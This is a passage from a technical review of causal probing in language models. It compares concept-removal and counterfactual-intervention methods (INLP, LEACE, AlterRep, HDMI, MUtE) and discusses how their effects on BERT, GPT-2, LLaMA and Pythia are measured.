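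Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report how much accuracy improves when they add the labels, but these gains are misleading. To add the labels, they had to change the output component, which by itself lowered the edited models' accuracy. After mean projection on dependency labels, for instance, accuracy was 0.24% in this set-up, compared with 79.49% in the main experiment. The rise to 96.75% with the labels is therefore mostly due to retraining the output component. Measuring the labels' own contribution would require a comparison with a version retrained without them.

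### Which words still suffer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the effect of removing coarse part of speech by word class. The table gives the original accuracy in percent and the loss in percentage points, with negative losses for improvements:

| Word class | Original accuracy | Loss, INLP | Loss, mean projection | Loss, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 88.24 | 79.41 | 67.65 | 67.65 |
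| Conjunction | 80.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 60.00 |
| Pronoun | 100.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Particle | 100.00 | 44.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Punctuation | 74.47 | 31.91 | 2.13 | 4.26 |
| Adposition | 56.52 | 21.74 | 0.00 | −8.70 |
| Adverb | 54.55 | 18.18 | 0.00 | 18.18 |
| Noun | 53.85 | 16.24 | 5.13 | −0.85 |
| Verb | 42.31 | 9.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjective | 16.67 | 0.00 | −4.17 | 0.00 |
| Numeral | 22.22 | −11.11 | 0.00 | −11.11 |

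As in the original experiments, the model loses far more accuracy on determiners and conjunctions than on nouns and verbs, and the difference is even clearer with the exact methods. But exact removal causes no loss on adpositions or on particles, which had the largest loss in the original breakdown.

The samples appear very small. Every figure for conjunctions is a multiple of 20% and every figure for pronouns is a multiple of 50%, which is consistent with samples of about five conjunctions and two pronouns. The results for determiners are consistent with a sample of 34. The paper presents this breakdown with its results for visible words, but the original accuracy of 42.31% for verbs is consistent only with hidden words.

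Exact removal also doesn't explain why predictions of determiners get so much worse. "The" and "a" are so common that the average vector for determiners largely reflects those two words. Making that average equal to those of the other classes could therefore remove what the output step needs to predict them.

### Hidden words

The results for hidden words, with BERT's original accuracy at 56.98%, follow the same pattern:

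| Edit to the final layer | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 16.96 | 13.94 | 33.29 |
| Random, matched to INLP | 9.24 | 4.67 | 54.29 |
| Mean projection | 44.61 | 34.20 | 48.56 |
| Random, matched to mean projection | 56.70 | 56.69 | 56.87 |
| LEACE | 48.20 | 37.60 | 50.44 |
| Random, matched to LEACE | 56.54 | 56.58 | 56.74 |

For the coarse tags, INLP deleted 240 directions in both studies and left almost the same accuracy (33.29%, against 33.28% in the original study). LEACE lowered accuracy by 6.54 points, compared with 23.69 for INLP. The LEACE loss is 11% of the accuracy before removal for masked words, against 4% for visible words. This would make sense if part of speech mattered more when BERT has to infer a word from its context.

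INLP again appears to fail its control for dependency labels and the fine tags, but the control again deleted too much. For the fine tags, the control removed 900 random directions, and therefore everything in the vectors, while INLP removed at most 448 dimensions. In the original study, deleting 675 random directions left accuracy at 24.69%. Deleting only 448 should leave it higher, well above INLP's 13.94%.

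With gold labels, accuracy exceeds the unedited BERT's for every property and method, ranging from 61.95% to 66.95%. In the original study, accuracy with gold dependency labels reached only 20.46% after INLP had deleted everything. Full recovery is still weak evidence that a method removed nothing else, because the label gives the output step new information about a hidden word.

### Averages and outliers

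Dobrzeniecka and colleagues warn that mean projection is sensitive to outliers. If nine of a label's ten vectors have the value 0 on some coordinate and the tenth has the value 20, their average is 2. Mean projection would then partly delete this coordinate for every word because of one vector. Outliers matter most for rare labels, which have few other vectors to balance them.

They propose removing outliers before computing the averages. This may give a more representative direction, but the averages over all the words, including the outliers, will then generally remain unequal, so linear guardedness is no longer guaranteed for the full data.

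They recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less compute, and adding LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. LEACE would help with the unnecessary changes that mean projection makes to the rest of the vector, but it would not solve a problem with outliers, because it makes the same averages equal and deletes the same directions as mean projection.

### What the size of a drop means

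Both repeats support the original finding that BERT's predictions depend on directions that encode part of speech, but their estimates of how strong this dependence is differ from the original. For visible words, the estimated loss from removing the coarse tags ranges from 3.94 points with LEACE to 32.20 in the original experiment, although the model and output step are the same.

Two methods can remove the same linear information and still produce different drops in accuracy, so a larger drop is not a reason to prefer a method. Mean projection and LEACE both remove all linear information about dependency labels from the vectors used to compute the edit, yet accuracy falls by 14.63 points with mean projection and 7.30 with LEACE. The additional 7.33 points reflect where mean projection moves the vectors, not a more complete removal of linear information.

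An edit that removed nothing would cause no drop, so the smallest drop isn't automatically the best estimate either. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore trained new probes on the edited vectors. For the fine tags, with a majority baseline of 13.22%, the probes scored 10.79% after INLP, 16.66% after mean projection and 16.28% after LEACE. The exact methods seem slightly less thorough by this measure, but their guarantee concerns the loss on the data used to compute the edit, and a probe can exceed the majority baseline in accuracy without violating that guarantee. The order was reversed for the coarse tags, where the probes scored 33.91% after INLP, above the baseline of 31.76%, but only 24.06% after mean projection and 25.87% after LEACE.

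## Measuring the removal with independent probes

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues checked for leftover information by training new probes on the edited vectors. These probes can adapt to an edit, but BERT's output step cannot because its weights stay fixed. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) instead trained their probes only on unedited vectors. They compared methods that remove a property with methods that switch its value, such as from singular to plural. By their measures, removal did worse in nearly every layer of BERT.

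### Validation probes

Canby and colleagues call their independent probes validation probes. A validation probe takes a vector and assigns a probability to each value of a property. They treat these probabilities as a measure of what the vector encodes. For example, they take a probability of 1 for "singular" to mean that the vector encodes a singular subject with complete certainty.

A validation probe is a classifier, so it may rely on correlated features, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved for the classifiers that guide removal. To guard against this, Canby and colleagues train the validation probes on different sentences from those used for the concept classifiers, and choose those sentences so that the properties under study are statistically independent.

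Canby and colleagues' target property is the number of a sentence's subject. The bystander, which an edit should leave unchanged, is the number of another noun just before the verb. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the subject is singular and the bystander noun is plural. The two numbers are slightly correlated in ordinary text. Among the test sentences with a bystander noun, that noun was singular in 86% of those with a singular subject and 71% of those with a plural one. A probe for the subject's number could rely on this correlation, so they discard training sentences at random until it disappears. They leave it in the data for the concept classifiers, because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice.

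When the bystander property is statistically independent of the property being probed, it no longer predicts that property, but a probe might still use it to widen its margin. This precaution also works only for properties that can vary separately, which part of speech and word identity cannot.

### From probabilities to scores

Completeness measures how fully an edit changed the target property. It uses the total variation distance *δ*(*p*, *q*) between the validation probe's probabilities after the edit, *p*, and the ideal probabilities, *q*. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two.

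For removal, Canby and colleagues take the ideal to be a uniform distribution *u*, which gives each of the property's *k* values a probability of 1/*k*. The formula is

completeness = 1 − *k*/(*k* − 1) × *δ*(*p*, *u*).

The factor *k*/(*k* − 1) scales the distance so that completeness is 0 when the probe is completely certain. Suppose the probe gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after removal of a two-valued property. The distance from (0.5, 0.5) is half of 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

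After a counterfactual intervention, the probe would ideally give the new value a probability of 1. Completeness is 1 − *δ*(*p*, *q*), which equals the probability the probe actually gives the new value. For example, if an edit was meant to change a subject from singular to plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed the bystander. It compares the bystander probe's probabilities before the edit, *p*, with those after it, *p*′:

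selectivity = 1 − *δ*(*p*′, *p*)/*m*.

The divisor *m* is the largest distance any edit could produce from the same starting probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 before the edit and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the distance is 0.2 and *m* is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. Elazar and colleagues also called their gold-label control selectivity, but it measures something else.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), where *C* is completeness and *S* is selectivity. It is low if either score is low. For example, if the probe was certain of the property, an edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

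### Six interventions on BERT

Canby and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences, hid the verb, and checked whether BERT gave the correct form ("locks") a higher probability than the wrong one ("lock"). They trained the validation probes on 40% of the sentences and the classifiers for the interventions on another 40%, then tested on the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences. They edited only the vector at the position of the hidden verb.

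Two of the six methods, INLP and RLACE, remove the subject's number. RLACE trains a linear classifier and a projection against each other. The classifier learns to predict the property, and the projection learns to prevent that prediction by deleting a fixed number of directions.

The other four methods switch the number. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but after it deletes a vector's component along each classifier's direction, it adds a new component on the other side of the boundary. To move a vector to the negative side, it computes

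*h*′ = *Ph* − *α* × Σ |*w*·*h*| *w*,

where *P* is INLP's projection, the sum runs over the classifiers' directions *w*, and *α* controls the size of the step. To move the vector to the positive side, it adds the sum.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, INLP subtracted (1.2, 1.6, 0) from (2, 1, 3), which left (0.8, −0.6, 3). With *α* = 1, AlterRep subtracts the same amount again, which gives (−0.4, −2.2, 3). The component along the classifier's direction changes from 2 to −2, so the edited vector is the mirror image of the original across the boundary.

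*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (2021) introduced AlterRep to study sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. After "the skater the officers love", the verb must agree with "skater" because the verb lies outside the clause. If the model follows English grammar, editing the vector to encode a position inside the clause should make a plural verb, which agrees with "officers", more likely. Removal allows only the prediction that performance will get worse, which could also result from general damage.

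The remaining three methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on fooling classifiers. Each uses a small neural-network probe and changes the vector to make the probe predict the new number. FGSM takes a single step, moving every coordinate by the same amount *ε* in whichever direction makes that prediction more likely. PGD takes 40 smaller steps while keeping each coordinate within *ε* of its original value, and AutoAttack combines several such procedures. All three can use non-linear information.

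### The scores

Each method has a setting for its strength, such as the number of directions that INLP deletes. Canby and colleagues report final-layer scores at the setting with the highest reliability:

| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
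| FGSM | Non-linear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Non-linear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

INLP worked best when it removed eight directions, whereas Elazar and colleagues removed at least 22 for each of their properties. Stronger settings generally raised completeness but lowered selectivity, and neither removal method reached high completeness at any setting up to 40 directions.

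The three non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The best scores in any layer came from FGSM and PGD in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode task-relevant information less linearly in its early and middle layers than in its last ones. They expect the information that distinguishes one output from another to be linearly separable by the final layer, whereas an early vector still passes through many non-linear steps before BERT predicts a word. They warn against assuming that linear representations found in the final layer also occur earlier.

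These figures come from a February 2025 revision. In the later conference version, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) conclude that non-linear interventions are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones, and the abstract no longer lists the poor performance of removal among the main findings. AlterRep, a linear method, had the highest reliability in the last three layers in the February revision, so the ranking evidently depends on details of the experiment.

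The selectivity scores cover only one bystander, the other noun's number, so an edit could delete the verb's tense or meaning and still score 1. Only about a sixth of the test sentences contain such a noun. The bystander probe was 88.4% accurate in the final layer, not far above the 81.5% it would score by always predicting "singular". If a probe relies mostly on this base rate, its predictions will change little whatever the edit does, which makes edits look more selective than they are.

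### The effect on BERT's choice of verb

Before any edit, BERT chose the correct form 98.62% of the time. AlterRep reduced its accuracy to almost zero at most settings. The non-linear methods could reduce accuracy as much, but only at settings stronger than their most reliable ones. INLP reduced accuracy more at its more reliable settings, while RLACE had about the same effect at every level of completeness.

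Canby and colleagues take this relationship as a strong indication that more reliable methods give stronger and more consistent results. But the size of the effect isn't a fair way to compare removal with switching. If an edit switches every subject's number and BERT uses the new number, it gets every verb wrong, whereas if the edit only removes the number, BERT will still get some verbs right by chance. About 70% of the test subjects are singular, so always choosing the singular form would score about 70%, and always choosing the plural about 30%. Even perfect removal might therefore lower accuracy by only 29 points, while a perfect switch would lower it by nearly 99.

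The experiment is also an unusually easy case. In the final layer, at the position of the hidden verb, the subject's number is practically the same information as the verb form BERT is about to predict. An edit that reverses one should reverse the other. Part of speech doesn't determine which word BERT predicts, so switching it might have a much less clear effect.

### A noun without a number

INLP and AlterRep start from the same classifiers, yet AlterRep's completeness was three times as high. Canby and colleagues conclude that the classifiers probably did not cause INLP's lower score. They suggest that removing a property has no counterpart in language. Switching from singular to plural corresponds to replacing "boy" with "boys", which gives an ordinary sentence, but removing number would require a noun with no number, which English does not have.

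If no sentence produces a vector without grammatical number, the validation probes were never trained on one, and their predictions may be unreliable. Canby and colleagues consider this a problem with removal by any method. It would also affect the main measurement in amnesic probing, since BERT's output step was never trained on such vectors either.

The argument is weaker for grammatical number than it looks, because some sentences leave the number open. For example, "the sheep ___ in the field" could be about one sheep or several, so both "is" and "are" fit. Such a sentence could provide a natural vector in which singular and plural are equally likely. One could compare such vectors with the edited ones to see whether removal produces anything similar. Comparable sentences are harder to find for part of speech, because the surrounding words usually determine it.

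AlterRep's vectors aren't guaranteed to be natural either, because the method only moves the original vector across a boundary and doesn't compute the one BERT would produce for "the boys". Its best setting for *α* was 0.1. With weight vectors of length 1, this would change the component in the three-dimensional example from 2 to −0.2 and give the vector (0.68, −0.76, 3). That is very close to INLP's (0.8, −0.6, 3), so it would be odd if only one of them had a natural counterpart. With longer weight vectors, the step would be larger and could go past the region where real plural nouns lie.

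### What a low completeness score means

A completeness of 0.33 for INLP means that the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of 0.83 on average. Completeness doesn't take into account whether the more probable number is the correct one, so this score doesn't show that most of the information survived.

Two different edits could both leave the probe always giving probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both would score 0.2. After the first edit, the probe gives 0.9 to the correct grammatical number every time, so the information is still fully available. After the second, it gives 0.9 to "singular" for every sentence, even if the subject is plural, so its output contains no information about the subject. Telling the two edits apart would require checking whether the probe's answers still vary with the true number.

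The uniform target causes this. In an appendix, Canby and colleagues distinguish two uses of removal. When engineers remove gender from vectors to make a hiring decision fairer, they have to account for new classifiers trained on the edited vectors. Such a classifier can learn how common each label is, so ideally its predictions match the overall distribution of labels. In amnesic probing, the network isn't trained on the edited vectors. Canby and colleagues argue that a vector with no information about grammatical number should make neither singular nor plural more probable, and that a validation probe should therefore give 0.5 to each, because it measures what the vector encodes, not what is true of the sentence.

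The validation probes learned how common each label is, because Canby and colleagues kept the original proportions when they selected the training data. About 70% of the subjects were singular. A probe trained to estimate probabilities from such data should give "singular" a probability of about 0.7 when it has no evidence of the subject's number. That answer scores only 0.6 against the uniform target, so base rates could explain part of INLP's low score, though not all of it. Training the validation probes on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would remove this difficulty.

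The score also depends on where an edit puts the vectors. Suppose that only one coordinate encodes number, with an average of 6 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones, and that the probe's boundary lies at 4. If the probe computes the probability of "singular" as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*x* − 4)</sup>), three edits that each set this coordinate *x* to a constant have very different scores:

| Value after removal | Probability of "singular" | Completeness |
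|---|---|---|
| 0, as with INLP | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4.8, the average over all subjects, as with LEACE | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 4, the probe's boundary | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three edits erase the subject's number completely, because each gives every sentence the same value. INLP scores worst because the probe treats zero as an extremely plural value. Canby and colleagues did not include LEACE among their six methods, so their results don't show how much of this disadvantage LEACE would avoid on real vectors.

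A high score on this measure is easier to get by switching than by removal. A singular subject moved to 2, the plural average, gets a completeness of 0.88, while one moved to −6, far beyond any normal plural, gets almost exactly 1. Removal scores 1 only if it puts the vector on the boundary, but a switch scores higher the further it moves the vector past the boundary.

An edit that sends every vector to the same point shows the difference more clearly. If the test data contain equally many singular and plural subjects, this edit scores 0.5 as a switch whichever point is used, because the probe's probabilities for singular and plural add up to 1 and so average 0.5. As a removal, the same edit can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the point. Canby and colleagues write that their framework does not favour either kind of intervention, but these cases suggest that it favours switching.

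The low scores expose a problem that retrained probes cannot detect. BERT's output step is fixed too, so if a validation probe classifies INLP's vectors as strongly plural, the output step may well do the same. The experiment would then have given every subject the same grammatical number, when it was meant to leave number unspecified. BERT's accuracy would still fall because BERT uses number, but the size of the fall would depend on how often the substituted value was correct.

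The scores also depend on the validation probe. The scores in the table come from small neural networks, which can detect non-linear traces that INLP is not designed to remove. With linear validation probes, INLP and RLACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity, but the methods ranked in the same order.

### Steering by the model's own output

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (May 2026) point out in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* that a probe's boundary may not match the way the model uses a property. Their method, hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), uses the model's output step instead of a concept classifier to choose the direction of the edit.

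The experimenter chooses two words, such as "is" and "are". HDMI changes the vector to increase the margin, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". Each word has a vector of output weights, so in the final layer the margin rises fastest in the direction *d* = *w*<sub>are</sub> − *w*<sub>is</sub>. For an earlier layer, HDMI computes the direction by backpropagating the margin's gradient through the later layers.

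Suppose *w*<sub>is</sub> = (2, 1), *w*<sub>are</sub> = (1, 2) and *h* = (3, 1). The scores are 7 for "is" and 5 for "are". Adding *d* = (−1, 1) to *h* gives (2, 2), and both words score 6. Adding *d* again gives (1, 3), and the scores are 5 for "is" and 7 for "are".

One step along *w*<sub>are</sub> alone would raise the score of "are" by 5 and the score of "is" by 4, because the two words have similar weights. Khorasani and colleagues prove that *d* gives the largest possible increase in the margin for an edit of a given length, and that using only the target word's weights can even reduce the margin. When they tried this simpler edit on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74 and selectivity hardly changed.

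They tested HDMI on that model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and on Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. They used Canby and colleagues' scores and the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, and by default they edited the final layer:

| Method | LLaMA completeness | LLaMA selectivity | LLaMA reliability | Pythia completeness | Pythia selectivity | Pythia reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
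| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

AlterRep's reliability was 0.83 for BERT but is much lower for Pythia. Khorasani and colleagues did not test a removal method, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that removal does worst.

They also used CausalGym, a set of grammatical tests made of sentence pairs such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", where the next word should be "he" or "she". HDMI matched or beat the other methods on most of these tests. But on one about a missing subject, its selectivity for LLaMA was only 0.47, and its reliability was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

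The selectivity scores on CausalGym are hard to interpret because the bystander was the most recent preposition near the end of the prompt. On several tests, every method had a selectivity of exactly 1. Presumably the prepositions in those sentences hardly varied, so the bystander probe could give the same answer before and after any edit. Some completeness scores also look like the result of a constant answer. On several Pythia tests, AlterRep had a completeness of exactly 0.5, the score it would get if the target probe gave the same answer for every edited vector.

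HDMI does not use a concept classifier, but it tests something different from amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues choose directions that predict a property and then observe whether the output changes. HDMI selects directions because they change the output, so if the model switches from "is" to "are", that is no evidence that it uses number. But if a validation probe's prediction also switches from singular to plural, the directions that control the choice of verb overlap with those that predict the subject's number. Khorasani and colleagues therefore evaluate HDMI with validation probes, not with the model's output.

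This makes HDMI difficult to apply to part of speech. A researcher would have to choose words to stand for "noun" and "verb", and those words would also differ in meaning. HDMI can raise the combined score of several words at once, which might average out some of these differences.

### Removal as one half of a switch

Canby and colleagues treat removal and switching as competing approaches, but Saillenfest shows in *MUtE* that ideal removal also provides a way to switch. Each class has its own reversible transformation, and all of them lead to the same distribution. Applying the singular transformation and then the inverse of the plural one therefore switches a singular vector to plural.

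In the example where singular subjects average 6 and plural subjects average 2, the simplest transformation for each class subtracts that class's average. A singular subject at 6.5 becomes 0.5 after removal. Adding the plural average to 0.5 gives 2.5, the subject's plural counterpart. A plural subject at 2.5 also becomes 0.5. In general, a vector and all its counterparts share the same erased vector.

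This partly answers the objection that an erased vector corresponds to no sentence. The vector represents what a pair of sentences, one singular and one plural, have in common. But a frozen output step still can't decode it correctly, because the shared distribution in MUtE approximates a bell curve centred on zero in every direction, and BERT's output step was not trained on vectors of that kind. The switched vectors should have the same distribution as the real vectors of the new class, so they are more suitable for feeding back into the network.

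Saillenfest tested the switch on short biographies by changing the gender that their vectors encoded and then using a separate network to turn the edited vectors back into text. This allows a check that doesn't depend on a validation probe, since one can count how many gendered words, such as "he" and "her", match the new gender. The test used the true gender labels and 628 texts. BLEU, a measure of how much wording two texts share, compares the output with versions in which simple rules had replaced the gendered words:

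| Edit to the vector | Gendered words that match the new gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Add the difference between the class averages | 46% | 61.0 |
| Linear transport, which also matches the classes' spread | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| None: vector of the rule-based text | 98% | 78.7 |

Saillenfest says the simpler edits got higher BLEU scores largely because they changed too little. That can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors of the rule-based texts led to the highest scores on both measures. MUtE also changed information unrelated to gender. In one biography, a man with a degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina became a woman with a degree from a college in South Carolina and a doctorate from "Eric University in Pennsylvania". Canby and colleagues found the same conflict between completeness and selectivity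 in their probe scores.

Saillenfest observed on artificial data that when MUtE's classifier gets a vector's class wrong, the switch moves the vector roughly opposite to the intended direction. Using true labels would prevent this, but the switch would still depend on MUtE's assumption that changing the property mostly shifts a vector by a fixed amount. This may be reasonable for number, because "boy" and "boys" differ in little else, but for part of speech, there is no obvious single vector that "ran" should become if it were a noun.

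## Later studies of grammar and meaning that use removal

Grammatical number suits removal better than part of speech does, because a simple task, choosing between "goes" and "go" to match the subject, can't be solved without it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues applied amnesic probing to BERT on this task in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). BERT was already known to do the task well, so they assumed that it uses number and looked for where it encodes the number information it uses.

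### Grammatical number in BERT

Lasri and colleagues used INLP to edit one layer at a time, at either the subject noun or the blank in place of the verb. Edits to the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, while edits to the blank lowered it only in the last few layers. They concluded that grammatical number passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8. To find out how it gets there, they blocked attention, the step in which one token's vector takes in information from others. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Blocking every token's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40 points, which means that much of the information must travel through other words.

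They also swapped the edits: at the noun they deleted the directions that encode number in verbs, and at the blank they deleted those that encode number in nouns. Neither swap did any harm, so BERT seems to encode number separately for nouns and verbs.

An edit computed from nouns and verbs together harmed agreement at the noun but hardly at the blank. This may be because removing a property from a mixture doesn't necessarily remove it from each part. Suppose plural nouns are at (1, 0) and singular nouns at (−1, 0), while plural verbs are at (0, 1) and singular verbs at (0, −1). The plural average over the mixture is (0.5, 0.5) and the singular average is (−0.5, −0.5). Removing the direction that separates these averages makes both zero, but plural verbs are now at (−0.5, 0.5) and singular verbs at (0.5, −0.5), so verbs are still easy to classify by number. Experimenters should therefore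 train a concept classifier on the same kind of token they will edit.

Lasri and colleagues checked for general damage with random directions, and they cite the harmlessness of the swapped edits as further evidence against such damage. The swapped edits are a weak check, because a noun's vector may have only small components along the verb directions. Lasri and colleagues assumed without checking that INLP removed only number. That assumption matters less here than in ordinary word prediction, because "goes" and "go" have the same meaning and losing unrelated information shouldn't favour either.

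*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the question in Pythia-70M without a concept classifier. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Removing one such feature from the subject noun made the model less likely to produce singular verbs, and adding it to nouns that normally lack it had the opposite effect. This approach avoids a problem with trained classifiers, which tend to pick up whatever correlates with their labels, but the researchers still have to show that the feature represents number.

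### Removing attention heads from GPT-2

*Probing via Prompting* removed attention heads from a network instead of directions from its vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 144 of them. For each of five properties, the researchers trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, to make GPT-2 output the correct label. During this training, they pruned the heads that contributed least until 96 were left. To remove the property, they discarded those 96 heads and kept the other 48.

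They then measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted ordinary text. Its loss was 3.42 before any pruning:

| Heads discarded | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential to named entities | 93.81% | 15.91% | 4.22 |
| Essential to coreference | 90.54% | 78.33% | 3.97 |
| Essential to part of speech | 94.28% | 12.58% | 3.79 |
| Essential to phrase type | 86.66% | 35.66% | 3.75 |
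| Essential to semantic roles | 85.46% | 33.36% | 3.62 |
| Random | – | – | 3.52 |

Most of the damage comes from removing two-thirds of the heads, regardless of which ones. Random pruning alone lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 3.3% to 0.1%. The properties account for at most a further 0.70 increase in loss, and semantic roles account for only 0.10.

The paper concludes that probe accuracy does not reflect a property's importance, in agreement with Elazar and colleagues. Ranking the properties by accuracy and by importance gives different orders, but the rank correlation is 0.7. With five properties, only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant, so the experiment can't show whether the two are related. Measuring accuracy relative to the majority baseline lowers the correlation to 0.1, whereas the same correction raised it in Elazar and colleagues'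 data.

Here the prefix and the pruning together serve as the concept classifier. To check the removal, the researchers tested the labelling task with only the 48 remaining heads, and accuracy on part of speech was 1.9%. A newly trained probe could get 12.58% by always giving the most common label, so the low score probably means the old prefix no longer worked, not that the information was gone. The researchers acknowledge that discarding heads may also remove other information, and they treat the results only as an indication of relative importance.

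### Phrases in unfamiliar positions

Kumon and Yanaka used removal to study how a network handles sentence structures absent from its training text. In their training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" describe only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test sentences attach them to indirect objects ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or to subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). A network that has learned how phrases combine should handle both, an ability known as compositional generalisation.

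They trained small networks, with three encoder and three decoder layers, on 80,000 generated sentences. Some translated English into Japanese, and others turned sentences into logical formulas, a task called semantic parsing. A ready-made language model would not have served, since it would already have seen such phrases in every position. Kumon and Yanaka also looked for a part of each network that generalised better than the whole, by learning which weights to switch off. The table gives the percentage of test sentences for which the entire output was correct:

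| Task | Network | Phrase on indirect object | Phrase on subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Whole | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Translation | Pruned | 91.4 | 57.0 |
| Semantic parsing | Whole | 55.3 | 0.1 |
| Semantic parsing | Pruned | 91.2 | 12.4 |

They then used LEACE to remove grammatical information at every layer, a method called concept scrubbing. Removing all phrase boundaries reduced the pruned networks' accuracy almost to zero. Removing all grammatical relations had the same effect on semantic parsing but not on translation.

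Kumon and Yanaka also removed only the boundaries of phrases that describe indirect objects. This should reduce accuracy on the new sentences to zero if a network uses their structure to handle them. Accuracy fell, but less than when they removed all boundaries. They concluded that the pruned networks partly rely on a method that ignores structure. In translation, accuracy with such removals hardly changed after the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, while the unedited pruned network kept improving. They inferred that the network learned the non-structural method first.

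This conclusion depends on complete removal, because surviving information would also keep accuracy above zero. After the narrow edit, the vectors still encode phrase boundaries in general and distinguish indirect objects from other words. A decoder that uses both might identify which phrase belongs to the indirect object, in which case the network would still be using structure. Kumon and Yanaka's whole-sentence probe scores don't rule this out, because a probe that never predicts a rare label fails on every sentence that contains that label.

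The claim that the networks need grammatical information has a different weakness. Kumon and Yanaka leave out random deletion and the return of the correct labels, two of the four tests that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues list. They instead showed that a new probe could still translate individual words from the edited vectors. But unlike the network's decoder, that probe could adapt to the edit, and a single wrong word from the decoder makes the whole sentence count as wrong. General damage may therefore explain some of the fall to zero.

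However, when Kumon and Yanaka removed information about the boundaries of phrases that describe direct objects, the networks pruned for subject phrases became considerably more accurate, especially in semantic parsing. General damage can't easily explain this improvement. The networks had apparently relied too heavily on the phrases' position in the training data.

Kumon and Yanaka found further support by changing the training data. They added sentences in which relative clauses describe indirect objects, as a hint that such objects can take a description. This raised the intact networks' accuracy on the new indirect-object sentences by about 40 points. Accuracy rose only slightly when LEACE removed the structure of those phrases, so most of the gain depended on that information.

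### Objects removed from boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied meaning rather than grammar in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. They gave language models short texts that place objects in seven numbered boxes, change the contents with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and end with "Box 2 contains the". The model has to complete the sentence with what is left in the box. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama-13B, a version of LLaMA trained further on computer code.

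To find where the model records a removal, Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for every combination of 100 objects and seven boxes. Each probe classified the object as never in the box, currently in it, or removed from it. One set of probes used the vector of the object's name in the instruction ("jar"), and another used the vector of the box number ("2"). Both sets were accurate, but the probes on the box number did better.

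They then projected the probes' directions out of one of these vectors, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. They used 100 examples per instruction type, all of which the model had answered correctly before the edit. They counted the edit as successful if the model named the removed object again and still named the other contents of the box.

In early layers, editing the object's name brought the object back, but editing the box number did not, although the probes detected the removal more accurately at the box number. Llama-3.1-70B gave a similar result. Both tokens encode the removal, but the model's answer seems to depend only on the object's name.

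A failed edit might mean that the probe missed some of the information, so Tang and colleagues tried stronger edits at the box number. They edited several layers together, pushed the vector across the probe's boundary and strengthened the signal that the object was present. None of these edits brought the removed object back into the model's answer. But when the instruction was to put an object into a box, editing the box number did stop the model from naming the new object. Edits at that position can therefore affect the answer, which makes the negative result for instructions to remove an object more believable. That result still depends on the probes, which could have found a direction the model doesn't use and missed one it does.

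The positive result also depends on the unchecked assumption that the probe's directions encode only the jar's removal. The probe has to distinguish "jar removed" from "no jar here", so its directions probably also identify the word "jar". Deleting them might leave the model with an instruction to remove something unspecified, and it would then keep listing the jar. Tang and colleagues' measure of success can't distinguish this from the deletion of a removal signal. Projecting out only the difference between "present" and "removed" would be a better test.

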